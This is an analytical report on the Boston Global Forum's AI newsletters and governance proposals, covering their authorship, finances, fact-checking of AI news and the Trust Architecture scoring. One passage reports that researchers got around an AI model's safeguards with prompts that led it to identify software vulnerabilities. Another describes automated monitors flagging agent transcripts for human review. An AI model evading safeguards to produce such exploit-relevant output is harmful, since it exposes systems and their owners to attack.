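# The Boston Global Forum's newsletters and reports on AI governance

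## What does the Boston Global Forum publish, and who writes it?

The Boston Global Forum (BGF) is a policy forum in Boston. It holds conferences, gives awards to political leaders and scholars, and publishes newsletters, reports and declarations, most of which now concern artificial intelligence. Four people founded it in 2012: Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts and the Democratic candidate for president in 1988; Nguyen Anh Tuan, the founder of an online newspaper in Vietnam; and the Harvard professors Thomas Patterson, a scholar of government and the press, and John Quelch, then at the business school. BGF releases most of its AI work under the name AI World Society (AIWS), a programme for a society governed with and around AI. Much of this work appears on the website of a sister institute, the Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation (MDI).

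### Founding and structure

The Boston Global Forum dates its founding to December 12, 2012. According to its *About* page, the first plan, which did not involve AI, was to take up mainly one topic a year, discuss it near the Harvard campus and online, and then propose solutions. Early topics were working conditions in Asian factories and, in 2014, peace and security in the Pacific. A Board of Directors runs the forum, and a Board of Thinkers advises it and helps choose the topic.

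MDI grew out of a fellowship programme that BGF paid for. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *History and Mission* traces its start to a lecture that Dukakis gave to the first fellows at his home in Brookline on September 23, 2015. The institute officially launched on September 9, 2017, at Harvard's Loeb House. Dukakis chaired its board and Tuan became its director. The other board members were Patterson, Nazli Choucri, David Silbersweig and John Savage. The mission statement at launch named cybersecurity and AI as the institute's two subjects.

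AIWS dates from the same year. Dukakis has written that it began at a meeting in his home in 2017, and Weldon (2025) repeats his account in *Boston Think Tank Brings Ethical AI Principles into Governance*, an article for an association of risk managers. By 2026 BGF was also using the name "AI Wisdom Society". Nguyen Anh Tuan's current official biography, Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, calls him the chief architect of the AI Wisdom Society.

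In practice BGF and MDI are hard to tell apart. Tuan is chief executive of one and director of the other. Dukakis chairs BGF and is chairman emeritus of MDI, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael S. Dukakis* (2013), a page that BGF has since rewritten. MDI's website carries BGF's "About" text, and its footer gives an address that is a branch of BGF's own. A third site has a menu entry for BGF's work with the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington. It also carries ordinary BGF news, such as Boston Global Forum's *Paul Nemitz and “The Human Imperative* (2021), a notice about a new book by a member of an AIWS committee.

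### The periodicals

BGF and MDI have issued four regular publications, not all of them at the same time.

| Publication | Format | Frequency | First known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Weekly | Newsletter | Weekly | January 26, 2016 |
| Shaping Futures | Print and digital magazine, later web articles | Twice a year at launch, about weekly in 2026 | Between late April 2018 and March 2019 |
| AIWS Weekly | Newsletter, with its items also posted on the web | Weekly | About March 2019 |
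| BGF Weekly | Newsletter, as web posts and short PDFs | Weekly | November 2023 |

The oldest newsletter accompanied a campaign to send proposals to the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, before its summit in Japan. In *Governor Michael Dukakis’ letter introducing the BGF’s 2016 initiatives*, Dukakis (2016) called it "BGF's G7 Weekly" and promised contributions from scholars, business leaders and policymakers. Two days later, Boston Global Forum (2016) announced that the newsletter had started, under the name BGF-G7 Summit Initiative weekly newsletter.

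Readers probably got something plainer than the letter suggested. On May 28, 2016, Whitcomb (2016) posted five short items on BGF's site, all dated Monday, May 30, which look like the contents of one issue. They point to other people's work, including a market analyst's view of the summit, Angela Merkel's remarks on sanctions against Russia, and a Washington Post series on Chinese censorship.

*Shaping Futures* probably launched between late April 2018 and about March 2019. The launch notice, Michael Dukakis Institute's *Shaping Futures (Number 1 Issue)*, is undated, but the site numbers posts in the order staff create them, and the notice has a higher number than the institute's coverage of a conference held on April 25, 2018. In another post on the site, from about March 2019, institute staff introduced an MIT professor as a member of the magazine's editorial board. The notice promised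 print and digital editions twice a year, with white papers, think-pieces and articles drawn from the institute's events.

The title Shaping Futures now refers to what the Michael Dukakis Institute (MDI) calls an e-magazine, which consists of single web articles. In early August 2026, the four newest articles on MDI's *Publications* page were dated July 12, July 20, July 26 and August 2. One was about Anthropic's Claude, and another was about a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a global AI watchdog.

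AIWS Weekly is first mentioned in those posts of about March 2019, where the writer refers to "our AIWS Weekly newsletter last week". The month is inferred from an item that places Donald Trump's executive order on AI, signed in February 2019, in the previous month. BGF Weekly is first mentioned in November 2023, in a credit line under the title of a column that BGF posted along with Boston Global Forum's *Beth Noveck*. Either newsletter may have started before its first mention.

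Longer works come out irregularly. MDI's site lists reports and papers separately from e-books, and BGF's site has one section for statements and another for papers and reports. MDI updates its lists less often than the magazine comes out. In August 2026, the newest item in its list of reports was a conference keynote from December 2024, and the newest e-book was a tribute to Dukakis from February of that year.

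BGF invites visitors to its *Social* page to subscribe to its newsletter, but no circulation figure for any of these publications is public.

### One text in several places

Counting posts overstates BGF's output because some texts are posted on more than one site. For example, the announcement of the first newsletter appeared on BGF's site, and nearly the same text appeared on MDI's site as a press release from the distributor Marketwired (Boston Global Forum, 2016).

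Duplication is routine in the newsletters. The AIWS Weekly item that the March 2019 writer had in mind was about DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and an item on DARPA also appears further down the same web page as an ordinary post. BGF Weekly works the same way. In autumn 2025, "BGF Weekly: Reflections on Peace for Gaza" ran in Boston Global Forum's *News* among award notices and acceptance speeches. BGF's sister institute, the Michael Dukakis Institute, also publishes work by BGF's chief executive, Tuan. Its *Shaping Futures* carried his article on building an AI World Society in Vietnam in September 2024. Some repetition is accidental, as when Boston Global Forum staff listed the agenda of an April 2025 conference twice in a row.

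The archive of *Shaping Futures*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's magazine, runs to 43 pages. One page near the early end has nine entries, four of which are embedded videos with no text. Another is a speech that Estonia's president gave at a summit in Tallinn in September 2017. Such material predates the first issue, so the institute must have filed older posts under the magazine's name.

### Signed and unsigned work

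Tuan's name recurs most often, and he worked in publishing before BGF. His official biography describes him as the founder, chief executive and first editor-in-chief of VietNamNet, Vietnam's pioneering online newspaper, from 1997 to 2011. An earlier version, Boston Global Forum's *Nguyen Anh Tuan* (2014), adds that the paper raised political topics for reform under his leadership, and that he started a live online format in which readers could question politicians and foreign dignitaries.

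Some outside evidence supports this. The University of California, San Diego hosted him for two weeks in May 2011, and the Cowhey Center on Global Transformation's *Nguyen Anh Tuan* lists him as VietNamNet's former editor-in-chief and as the founder of VietNet, the country's first internet service provider. He gave a public lecture there on ten years of the media in Vietnam and their role in reform. Visiting speakers often supply their own biographies, so the page is stronger evidence for the visit and the lecture than for the details of his career.

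He also used his newspaper title, editor-in-chief, at BGF. In 2014 BGF called him co-founder, editor-in-chief and chief executive, and in the newsletter announcement of January 2016 he was still "CEO and Editor-in-Chief". His current biography lists him as co-founder, co-chair and chief executive, but not as an editor of BGF.

The authorship of the longer works is fairly clear. Tuan wrote *America at 250: A Beacon for the AI Age* with Dukakis, and a book on thirty years of partnership between the United States and Vietnam with Patterson. The three men also wrote *The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security* (Dukakis, Nguyen and Patterson, 2015), a code of conduct for the internet published by BGF. BGF was unusually exact about who did what on the code, saying that Tuan "conceived and developed" the draft and that security experts, whom it did not name, contributed to it. *The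 BGF-G7 Summit Inititative report* (Choucri, Corr and colleagues, 2017), a report to the G7, lists nine contributors but does not indicate who wrote which part.

Two people have signed many of the newsletters. One is Robert Whitcomb, whose byline is on the G7 items of 2016. He appears to be the New England journalist of that name who edits the website New England Diary and who, according to that site, is a former editorial-page editor of The Providence Journal. The identification is fairly safe because the site also carried notices of BGF events in the spring of 2016.

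The second is Minh Nguyen. BGF called her the newsletter's editor in November 2023 and its chief editor in August 2024. In both years she wrote its "Four Pillars" column, a weekly commentary on a group of powers, including Europe, that BGF wants to see united against authoritarian states. The column reads as her personal opinion. In August 2024, for example, she apologised for sounding like a broken record and argued that Ukraine's advance into Russia's Kursk region showed that it could win the war with enough aid.

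Most of the items published around such columns are unsigned. Of five consecutive posts by Boston Global Forum staff that month, only two are signed, Minh Nguyen's column and an appeal by Tuan for partners in an AI project. The other three are about a training course, a memorial event in Taipei and a speech by an award winner. None of the nine items on MDI's March 2019 page has a byline, and the only named writer is a professor whose letter staff pasted into one of them. In these items, "we" means BGF or AIWS.

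Titles can also mislead readers about who wrote a piece. In early 2026, the Boston Global Forum's *America Civic Voice (ACV)* page carried a post titled "New Year's Reflection by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae". The post is an unsigned BGF summary of the Japanese prime minister's message, with a comment on what it means for AIWS.

The websites attach an account name to a post, but staff accounts put up most items, whoever wrote them, so only a signature in the text itself is good evidence of authorship. One staff account posted both Boston Global Forum (2016) material on MDI's site and BGF's *Leaders telling a different story* on BGF's site, so at least one person has worked for both. A staff account also posted the 2015 code of conduct, though the text names its three authors. In 2019, an account in Minh Nguyen's name posted both BGF's *AI World Society Roundtable on AI-Healthcare at AI World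 Conference and Expo* and an item that ends with a link to "the original article" elsewhere.

The editorial boards also don't seem to edit much. The Boston Global Forum's *Editorial Board* has eight members, including Patterson, Tuan, the television host Llewellyn King, the Turkish journalist Yavuz Baydar and John Huey, whom BGF describes as editor-in-chief of the magazine company Time Inc. BGF says the board's duties are to help choose the annual topic, find speakers and manage publicity, and does not mention checking copy.

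Shaping Futures has a separate board. In March 2019 MDI named only one of its members, Thomas Kochan, a professor of management at MIT. Alongside, it printed a letter in which he recalled taking part in a BGF forum "several years ago", noted that the group had recently turned to AI, and asked it to publicise his online course. The letter does not read as if he was editing the group's magazine.

### Finances

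American charities file a public yearly tax return, Form 990. MDI files one, but searches of public records turn up none under BGF's own name, so only part of the finances is visible.

Siviq, a website that republishes such returns, has MDI's for 2024. The institute took in $232,616, nearly all from contributions, spent $104,879, and had no employees. Tuan, as treasurer, received $26,000 for an average of twenty hours a week, while Dukakis, as president, and Patterson, as a director, each worked two hours a week without pay. The three were the only voting board members, and MDI counted none of them as independent. No outside accountant audited the accounts.

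Contributions were close to $130,000 in both 2020 and 2021 and $139,668 in 2022. Cause IQ's *Michael Dukakis Institute* profile shows total revenue of one dollar for 2023, against expenses of $91,821. Tuan's pay that year was $14,000.

Little in these accounts relates to publishing. The largest expense in 2024 was $39,882 for conferences and meetings, followed by Tuan's pay and $12,944 for travel. The three programmes MDI described to the tax authorities were all events: meetings in Tokyo with the Shinzo Abe Initiative, a conference at Harvard for the science-policy scholar Alondra Nelson, and another to honour President Macron of France with the World Leader for Peace and Security award. That award is BGF's, so MDI's money evidently pays for some of BGF's activity.

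MDI reported nothing for information technology and $303 for office expenses. It also reported $10,000 for "outside services", which might include editors or web staff, but the return gives no breakdown. The people who produce the weekly newsletter are therefore volunteers, contractors paid from that $10,000, or employees on a payroll that MDI's returns do not cover.

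## How does the newsletter treat AI news?

Most of the newsletter's AI articles, whoever writes them, summarise news reported elsewhere in a few paragraphs and then connect it to an AIWS concept. In 2026 BGF sometimes labelled the connecting passage "BGF Lens". At other times the passage began with "For AIWS" or "From BGF's perspective".

### From a cancer test to a mouse's brain

In early 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave "breakthrough" status, which brings a faster review, to a cancer-diagnosis tool from the startup Paige.AI. The newsletter reported this on the same web page as AIWS's *Is the “Populist” Tide Retreating?* The item first explained that hospitals used AI for scheduling, staffing and billing but still rarely for diagnosis. It then summarised the company, which had started in early 2018 with technology from the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre, licensed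 the centre's digitised slides, and planned to begin with prostate cancer.

In the last paragraph, the writer connects the news to AIWS and mistakenly says that the FDA has "approved" the tool. The headline and summary mention only breakthrough status and a faster review. The writer says this supposed approval "reflects" the vision of AIWS and quotes that vision, a long sentence about AI helping people to find well-being, happiness and freedom. The sentence would suit almost any good news about AI. The only web address in the item is Paige.AI's own.

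The two parts of an item about Huawei on the same page are even more loosely connected. The writer first lists the Chinese company's AI products, including a cloud platform with 45 AI services, and notes that the US government regards the company as a security threat. The writer then describes the AIWS Ethics and Practices Index, a planned measure of how governments use AI, but doesn't explain how it would apply to Huawei, which is not a government.

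By autumn 2026 the newsletter had the same plan, but each part was longer. One article is about Gabriel Ocana-Santero, a doctoral researcher at Oxford who also runs the company Exin Therapeutics. On October 28, according to AIWS, he reported an experiment in which an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 5 from the American company Anthropic, planned and monitored an injection into the brain of a living mouse. He gave the agent nineteen candidate gene therapies, a mouse with a form of epilepsy, a motorised surgical rig with cameras, and the goal of reducing seizures. The agent chose the therapy and the brain region, worked out the coordinates from three published papers, and set the volume and timing. A licensed veterinarian approved every irreversible step. After a disruption, the agent calculated that the target was now outside the rig's range and declined to continue, even when urged. It was right,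 because an earlier manual adjustment had thrown the system off.

The writer is careful with this evidence, noting that the account has a single source, that nobody has peer reviewed it, that the effect on seizures is still unknown, and that the claim to be first is the researcher's own. But the writer does not say where the researcher published the account, which makes the story hard to follow up.

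In the connecting passage, which takes up about half of the article, the writer draws three lessons, each from one of the Beacon Papers, BGF's numbered position papers. The writer then proposes that any laboratory that lets an AI agent act on living organisms should have a named human who authorises each irreversible step, a hard stop that no software can override, and a complete record published with the results. The first two conditions closely match what Ocana-Santero had already done, since his rig had a veterinarian's approval and a physical emergency stop. Only the published record would have been clearly new. One of the lessons is a stretch. The writer calls the agent's refusal "Constructive AI Dissent", but an agent that stops because its target is out of reach seems closer to an error check than to a disagreement.

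Still, an article like this is much more useful than the one on Paige.AI, because it states three conditions a reader can disagree with rather than a hope for human happiness, which leaves little to disagree with.

The best use of the plan is probably *BGF – AIWS Responds To Bill Gates* (2026), Boston Global Forum's reply to Gates from late August. It gives a fair summary of his essay about the transition to AI over several paragraphs, including his own doubts, and provides the address of the original. Gates wants taxes to stop favouring machines over workers. BGF makes the specific objection that a tax on metered AI use would miss models running on privately owned hardware, because nobody bills for their use. BGF's answer, AI chips with built-in safeguards, needs far more defence than the article offers, but the objection has some force.

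### The reposts of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 and early 2022 the newsletter did much less of its own writing. BGF staff often copied several paragraphs of a press article, added a line saying where it first appeared, and ended with a standard paragraph on BGF's book *Remaking the World*. They did this with MIT Technology Review's *The new version of GPT-3 is much better behaved*, about a language model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and with four of the seven other posts on the same page. A fifth lacks only the source line, and the other two were BGF's own announcements. On a page from about September 2021, headed by Harvard Business Review's *How Midsize Companies Can Compete in AI*, the standard paragraph follows all five press excerpts and none of the four BGF items.

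That paragraph names famous contributors to the book, such as Ursula von der Leyen and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and then lists BGF's concepts. The same text appears word for word under an article about Chinese AI and one about cybercrime, so it cannot be a comment on either.

Unlike the later articles, the reposts let a reader see exactly where the outside text stops and BGF's begins. But staff left out the authors' names and put the credit at the end. In one excerpt on the 2021 page, the "we" in "we've recently developed the federal government's first framework" is the US Government Accountability Office. The early-2022 excerpt with no credit discusses a World Trade Organization forum held in 2018.

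### A small count

The early 2019 page has nine articles, and the autumn 2026 page has ten. The table shows how many articles on each page meet four tests. A link counts only if the article prints an address or an explicit invitation to read an outside page. The count excludes links attached to ordinary words, so the link figures are minimums. A proposal counts as concrete if it is a specific measure that some institution could adopt.

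| Test | Early 2019 (9 articles) | Autumn 2026 (10 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Names BGF, AIWS or another in-house concept | 9 | 10 |
| Names BGF or AIWS itself | 9 | 6 |
| Has a visible link to an outside page | 2 | 2 |
| Adds a concrete proposal | 2 | 3 |

Every article on both pages leads back to BGF in some way, but the vocabulary has changed. In 2026, four articles mention neither BGF nor AIWS and refer instead to the Beacon Papers or to phrases such as "Constitutional Silicon", which a newcomer might not recognise as in-house terms.

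The counts of proposals depend on judgement. Both articles counted for 2019 are about the same Ethics and Practices Index. A looser rule would raise the 2019 count from two to three by adding a model of government by AI. It would raise the 2026 count from three to five by adding advice to researchers on recording how AI made a discovery, and a demand that long-running AI agents have a mandate with a stated scope and end. Two pages are also a tiny sample of a weekly publication, so a difference of one or two articles means little.

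### Checking the facts

The Boston Global Forum's account of the US restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 is half right. Its *When a Nation Restricts a Model* says that the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and that Anthropic disabled the models worldwide because it couldn't tell foreign from domestic users in real time. This is correct. Anthropic announced the suspension of the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

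The next sentence has several errors. BGF wrote that the episode "escalated" when the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) testified that the model had "autonomously" gotten into almost every classified system the agency runs in only hours. The speaker was Senator Mark Warner, as AP reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). He spoke at a banking committee hearing on June 11, the day before the restrictions, and attributed the information to the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd. Warner did say that the tool "broke into" the systems, but an unnamed official told AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean that it could exploit them in that time.

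BGF could have avoided the mistake in its article, which introduces the BGF Weekly issue for June 29 to July 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) had already identified Warner as the speaker on June 24 and warned that a more dramatic version of the story went beyond the facts. BGF's source note refers to "NSA Senate testimony" and names no outlet.

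The error matters because BGF built its lesson on it. BGF wrote that the controversy was moving attention from misuse towards "the autonomous capability of the model itself". Yet the restrictions began with a worry about misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The article was also out of date almost at once. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. BGF mentioned neither step, although someone writing before the week began could have known only about the first.

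The newsletter did better with Anthropic's disclosure in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. The figure matches Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). AIWS also told readers that the company's models did not yet build their successors alone. It said the share had risen from "none" in February, which slightly rounds down the figure of less than 1 percent in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

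More importantly, AIWS left out how Anthropic measured the 26 percent and the figures it published on its oversight of AI agents. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the degree of automation, so the 26 percent is partly Claude's assessment of its own role. According to the oversight figures, which IT之家 reported, automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check, and about 50 of these go to human reviewers. These were the most relevant numbers in the release for an article arguing that humans must keep control of self-improving AI.

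AIWS also reported that on October 6 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, representing progress on 372 open problems, and that three were withdrawn within a day because of a sign error. A brief search found no OpenAI release with these numbers, so for now they are best attributed to the newsletter.

The newsletter reports that 162 of the manuscripts had their main results checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof. Results checked this way are proved, but the newsletter tends to treat them too cautiously. When OpenAI's models resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and verified the proof in Lean, the writer called it a "proposed resolution" awaiting scrutiny. The same article raises a better-founded concern about human understanding, which applies even to a proof that is certainly correct. The mathematician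 Terence Tao compared an automated proof to a guide who finds one path to a waterfall, after which people stop looking for others.

The weakest claim is BGF's statement, in a one-line item in mid-2026, that it "introduced the 'AI Assistant' name and concept in 2019". This cannot be true in the ordinary sense of the words, because Apple released its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and Google launched Google Assistant in 2016. BGF may have meant something narrower, perhaps an assistant with a defined role in its Social Contract for the AI Age, but it didn't say so in the item.

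### Covering the people it honours

BGF often writes about politicians and scientists it has given awards to. The clearest example is an early 2019 item about Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan, who had declined to deny nominating Donald Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. The item, which AIWS credited to CNN, has nothing to do with AI. It consists of two quotations from Abe and a reminder that BGF gave him an award in 2015. The award seems to be the reason for running the item.

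In 2026 BGF honoured Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as one of fifty "America 250: AI Pioneers". BGF disclosed this in the first sentence of its article on the June restrictions and again under his photograph. The honour does not seem to have softened BGF's treatment of him. Earlier in the year Amodei had refused to let the US military use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In an article posted alongside its *AI Companies and the State*, BGF agreed with both limits but argued that private companies "must not hold veto power over defense policy". It proposed five clauses for all government contracts instead. The first two restate Amodei's limits and add independent oversight and human command. The others cover logging, incident reports with emergency shutdown, and a ban on quietly widening a system's use.

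The criticism continued after the award. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* (2026) pointed out that Amodei was resisting his government's controls while asking it to lead the world on AI. So the awards probably affect whom BGF covers more than what it says about the recipients. The awards also serve BGF's campaigns. In its reply to Gates, BGF announced that Tuan had written to award recipients and the AI Pioneers in August, asking them to join a common effort.

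Boston Global Forum (BGF), however, does not describe Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, as an award recipient in its article on her March 2026 visit to Washington. Before the visit, BGF told readers that the summit would unveil a framework integrating economic security, AI innovation and BGF's own Social Contract for the AI Age. It also said the meeting would act as a "strategic bridge" to its May 1 conference at Harvard. BGF listed these predictions in the same numbered agenda as a state dinner and Japan's $550 billion investment pledge, but cited no statement from either government that its Social Contract would be discussed.

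### World events on BGF's calendar

On the sidelines of the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, officials discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American AI models. Boston Global Forum's *America at 250 and the Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026), a newsletter issue also posted on BGF's website on June 21, is about these talks. Its timeline, "A Year of Trust", has four entries. The first three are BGF's own white paper in March, its Harvard conference in May, and its launch in Tokyo on June 12 of the AIWS Trust Order, a proposed framework for governing AI. The G7 talks come fourth, as though they were the next step in the same effort.

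BGF did qualify this, conceding in the issue that the efforts "emerged from very different contexts". BGF's companion essay, *The Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026), explains more frankly that the talks arose because the United States had just cut off foreign access to its best models and close allies wanted it back. It adds that the G7 debate and the Trust Order "are not the same thing". The G7 debate concerns who may use the models, while the Trust Order is supposed to cover the standards and responsibilities that should govern AI in general.

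These admissions undermine most of the timeline. If the talks were a reaction to an American order of June 12, they would have happened without BGF's white paper, and BGF gives no evidence that anyone in Évian had read it. The shared word "trust" is weak evidence of a shared idea, since in the G7 talks it referred to which allies could be allowed to use American technology. Yet in the same essay BGF concluded that the international community was "now arriving at the very questions" its framework had addressed.

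The essay also makes much of the coincidence that the Tokyo launch and the American order fell on the same day. Both happened on June 12 local time, but Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. US Eastern time, when it was already the morning of June 13 in Tokyo.

BGF's inconsistent treatment of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI is harder to excuse. BGF first described the Lumina Declaration, a statement by Tuan on human dignity, as "welcoming and responding to" the encyclical. In its late August reply to Gates, BGF noted that the two texts had appeared on the same day, May 25, and presented them as two streams of work that had "converged on the same conclusion". A declaration that welcomes the encyclical would naturally agree with it, so the agreement is not evidence that BGF reached the Pope's conclusion independently.

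## What do the reports propose, and what became of the proposals?

Most of the longer reports from BGF and its sister institute propose a way to judge or govern AI, such as an index, a rating or a board. The designs have become much more detailed since 2018, but there is little sign that anyone has used them.

### The early proposals

In April 2018 BGF and MDI published a seven-layer model for governing AI as their report for that year's G7 summit. The layers are a charter, ethical frameworks, standards, national laws, international norms, public services and business applications. Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018) assume in *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* that humans are ultimately accountable for AI, and conclude that its reasoning and decisions must be open to audit. They called the model "aspirational and even idealistic".

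They also had a partner in the Club de Madrid, a group of former heads of state and government. Its president, Vaira Vike-Freiberga, co-chaired AIWS activities with Dukakis, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The BGF-G7 Summit Report*. The menu of the institute's website still reflects the model, with headings for "Charter and Ethics", "Standards", "Law, Norm" and "AI-Government".

In the next report, *AIWS Report about AI Ethics*, from December 2018, Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) reviewed the AI strategies of the G7 countries, Russia, China and India. They argued that governments could endanger everyone if they trusted each other too little to agree on common norms, and that no country should cite its special character as a reason to ignore those norms. To measure governments, they proposed a Government AIWS Ethics and Practices Index, which they planned to announce at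 an "AIWS Festival" in 2019.

The index probably never appeared in that form. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Reports and papers* page lists work from before and after December 2018, including a G7 initiative for 2019, but no government index. The closest successor seems to be the AI Social Contract Index of December 2020, which compared countries' AI policies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, then housed at the institute, produced it. The centre later became independent and continued the index under another name, so the idea may have lasted longer than any other early proposal.

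The Social Contract for the AI Age also dates from 2020. MDI published version 1.0 of the framework on May 5, then a text listing "original signatories", starting with Dukakis, on September 9. Its main proposal is a balance of power among citizens, governments, companies, civil society and AI assistants, with individuals keeping control of their own data. BGF still cites the contract often, mainly to support its own later projects.

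### How the Trust Architecture works

The most detailed proposal is Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture for the AI Age* (2026), a white paper dated March 15. It has three layers. The Trust Standards are eight requirements for an AI system: safety, transparency, human oversight, privacy, security, fairness and truthfulness, monitoring, and incident reporting. The Trust Infrastructure is the means of checking that systems meet them, including audits, monitoring and public dashboards. The Trusted Order is a voluntary association of countries and institutions. As far as their laws allow, members would accept a "Trust Passport" for highly rated systems instead of repeating the assessment themselves.

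Everything depends on the Trust Rating, a score from 0 to 100 for one AI system. For each standard, assessors give marks out of ten for design (D), operation (O) and evidence (E), and combine them:

S = 0.25D + 0.35O + 0.40E

They then average the eight results, with weights from 16 percent for safety down to 8 percent for incident reporting, and multiply by ten. A system that scores 80 or more is in tier T1, "Trusted". T2 starts at 60 and T3 at 40. A system below 40 is in T4, and members may not deploy it.

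Suppose a hospital wants a rating for a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The assessors give it 9 for design, 8 for operation and 8 for evidence on seven of the standards, so each of those scores 8.25. The evidence on fairness and truthfulness is weaker and gets only a 6, so that standard scores 7.45. It has a weight of 14 percent, and the total comes to 81.4, just inside T1.

But emergency healthcare is on BGF's list of high-risk uses. In these, a system needs at least 7 on every mark for safety, oversight, and fairness and truthfulness, or it drops to T3 whatever its total. The hospital therefore loses two tiers because of the single 6. The rule is sensible because an average can easily hide a single serious weakness.

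The ordinary tiers are less strict than BGF suggests. BGF describes independent verification as the main determinant of the score, but its marking guide gives a 6 to a standard that "appears to be met" when no independent verification is available. A system that scores 6 on every standard gets 60 overall, so it can be rated "Conditionally Trusted" without any outside verification.

The Trust Index extends the scoring to organisations and countries. An organisation's score has four components: the average rating of its AI systems (40 percent), the quality of its governance (25 percent), public trust (20 percent) and improvement (15 percent). If the hospital uses only the one tool and gets 70, 65 and 50 on the other three components, its score is 70.6. Those three numbers have to be invented, because BGF lists what goes into each component, such as staff training or complaint rates, but gives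 no weights for the items. Two careful assessors could therefore reach quite different totals. BGF also names an index for whole sectors but gives no formula for it.

Rewarding improvement is one of the more original ideas in the paper, but BGF's example doesn't illustrate it. BGF says that an organisation whose ratings rise from 55 to 72 may overtake one that has stayed at 70, but it would be ahead even without a reward for improvement. The actual effect is larger than the example suggests, and more debatable. The gap between the best and worst improvement scores is worth 15 points, which has the same effect as a 37.5-point difference in the average system rating. At the extreme, a hospital whose tools average 45, in the restricted tier, could tie with one whose tools average 82.

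For countries there are five dimensions. The scores in this table belong to an invented country with good regulation and weak defences against deepfakes.

| Dimension | Weight | Invented score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of AI systems in use | 25% | 80 | 20.0 |
| Quality of regulation | 20% | 85 | 17.0 |
| Oversight institutions | 20% | 80 | 16.0 |
| Civic information | 20% | 40 | 8.0 |
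| Public and democratic trust | 15% | 70 | 10.5 |
| Total | 100% | | 71.5 |

A country needs 75 to become a Full Partner, so this one would be an Associate Partner. Raising its civic information score to 60 would bring its overall score to 75.5. BGF adds that no country can be a Full Partner without basic protection of its information environment, but doesn't say what score counts as basic.

The framework sets no such minimum for democracy, so a country that scored zero for public and democratic trust could still reach 85 and qualify easily. This is odd for a framework that BGF calls "a democratic trust architecture".

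### Is it the first framework of its kind?

Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026) presents the architecture as the first framework to combine standards, measurement, enforcement and international cooperation, and as "the most comprehensive answer yet given". Its evidence is a table that compares the architecture with the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, the management standard ISO 42001, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

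AIWS does best in all twelve rows of the table, but BGF chose the rows. Several describe BGF's own inventions, including the three layers, a "Trust Emergency Protocol", and a "Culture and Humanity Layer" connected with the AIWS Film Park. The row on enforcement is about *voluntary* enforcement, so a law with fines counts as lacking the feature. AIWS would have come last in a row for legal force or for the number of AI systems assessed so far.

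The claim may still be true in a narrow sense, since none of the four comparators links the score of a single AI system to a country's standing in an international association. But a new combination of parts is a modest first, and some of the parts are older than BGF acknowledges. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation already stated that, as a rule, humans should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Yet BGF writes that no major framework defines decisions that people can never hand over to AI, and presents its Human-in-Command doctrine as filling the gap.

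The doctrine goes further than UNESCO in the details. BGF lists six areas, including criminal sentencing, lethal force and the removal of children from their families, in which AI may supply analysis but may not present it as a decision for someone to confirm. The person must enter their own decision, and the system must record it separately from the AI's analysis. This design requirement is probably the most usable idea in the paper.

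BGF doesn't aim to replace the other frameworks and would accept their paperwork as evidence. By its own account, its "pioneer claims" are still unproven, and it plans pilots to test them.

### Who controls the Standards Board?

A Standards Board of seventeen people is supposed to govern the standards. BGF stresses the board's "structural separation" from the forum, but at least five of the seventeen have held posts at BGF or MDI. They are Nguyen Anh Tuan, BGF's chief executive, who chairs the board; Dukakis, the honorary chair; Patterson; Choucri; and Alex Pentland of MIT, who leads the work on the rating method and is a BGF board member according to Boston Global Forum's *Designing Trust into the Age of AI Agents* (2026).

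BGF responds with several safeguards. The forum itself has no vote, and Tuan votes only to break ties. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and recuse themselves, and BGF promises to publish the disclosures and recusals. A three-person audit panel with no board members or BGF staff reviews the process every year.

These rules are better than those of many small organisations, but they don't limit the chair's main source of influence. Tuan heads the five-person executive committee, which sets the agenda, supervises the staff and takes emergency decisions. That matters more than a tie-breaking vote, which would hardly ever matter because major changes need twelve votes out of seventeen. The board also appoints the auditors, who can make binding recommendations about process but not about the content of the standards.

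Timing is a bigger problem, because in the same paper BGF schedules the board's first meeting for September 2029, after three years of pilots. Until then, BGF has to choose the weights, run the tests and interpret the results. Six weeks after the white paper, BGF stated in its *Beacon Declaration and Process for the AI Age* that it "holds the leading role in this effort", which seems a more accurate description than "structural separation".

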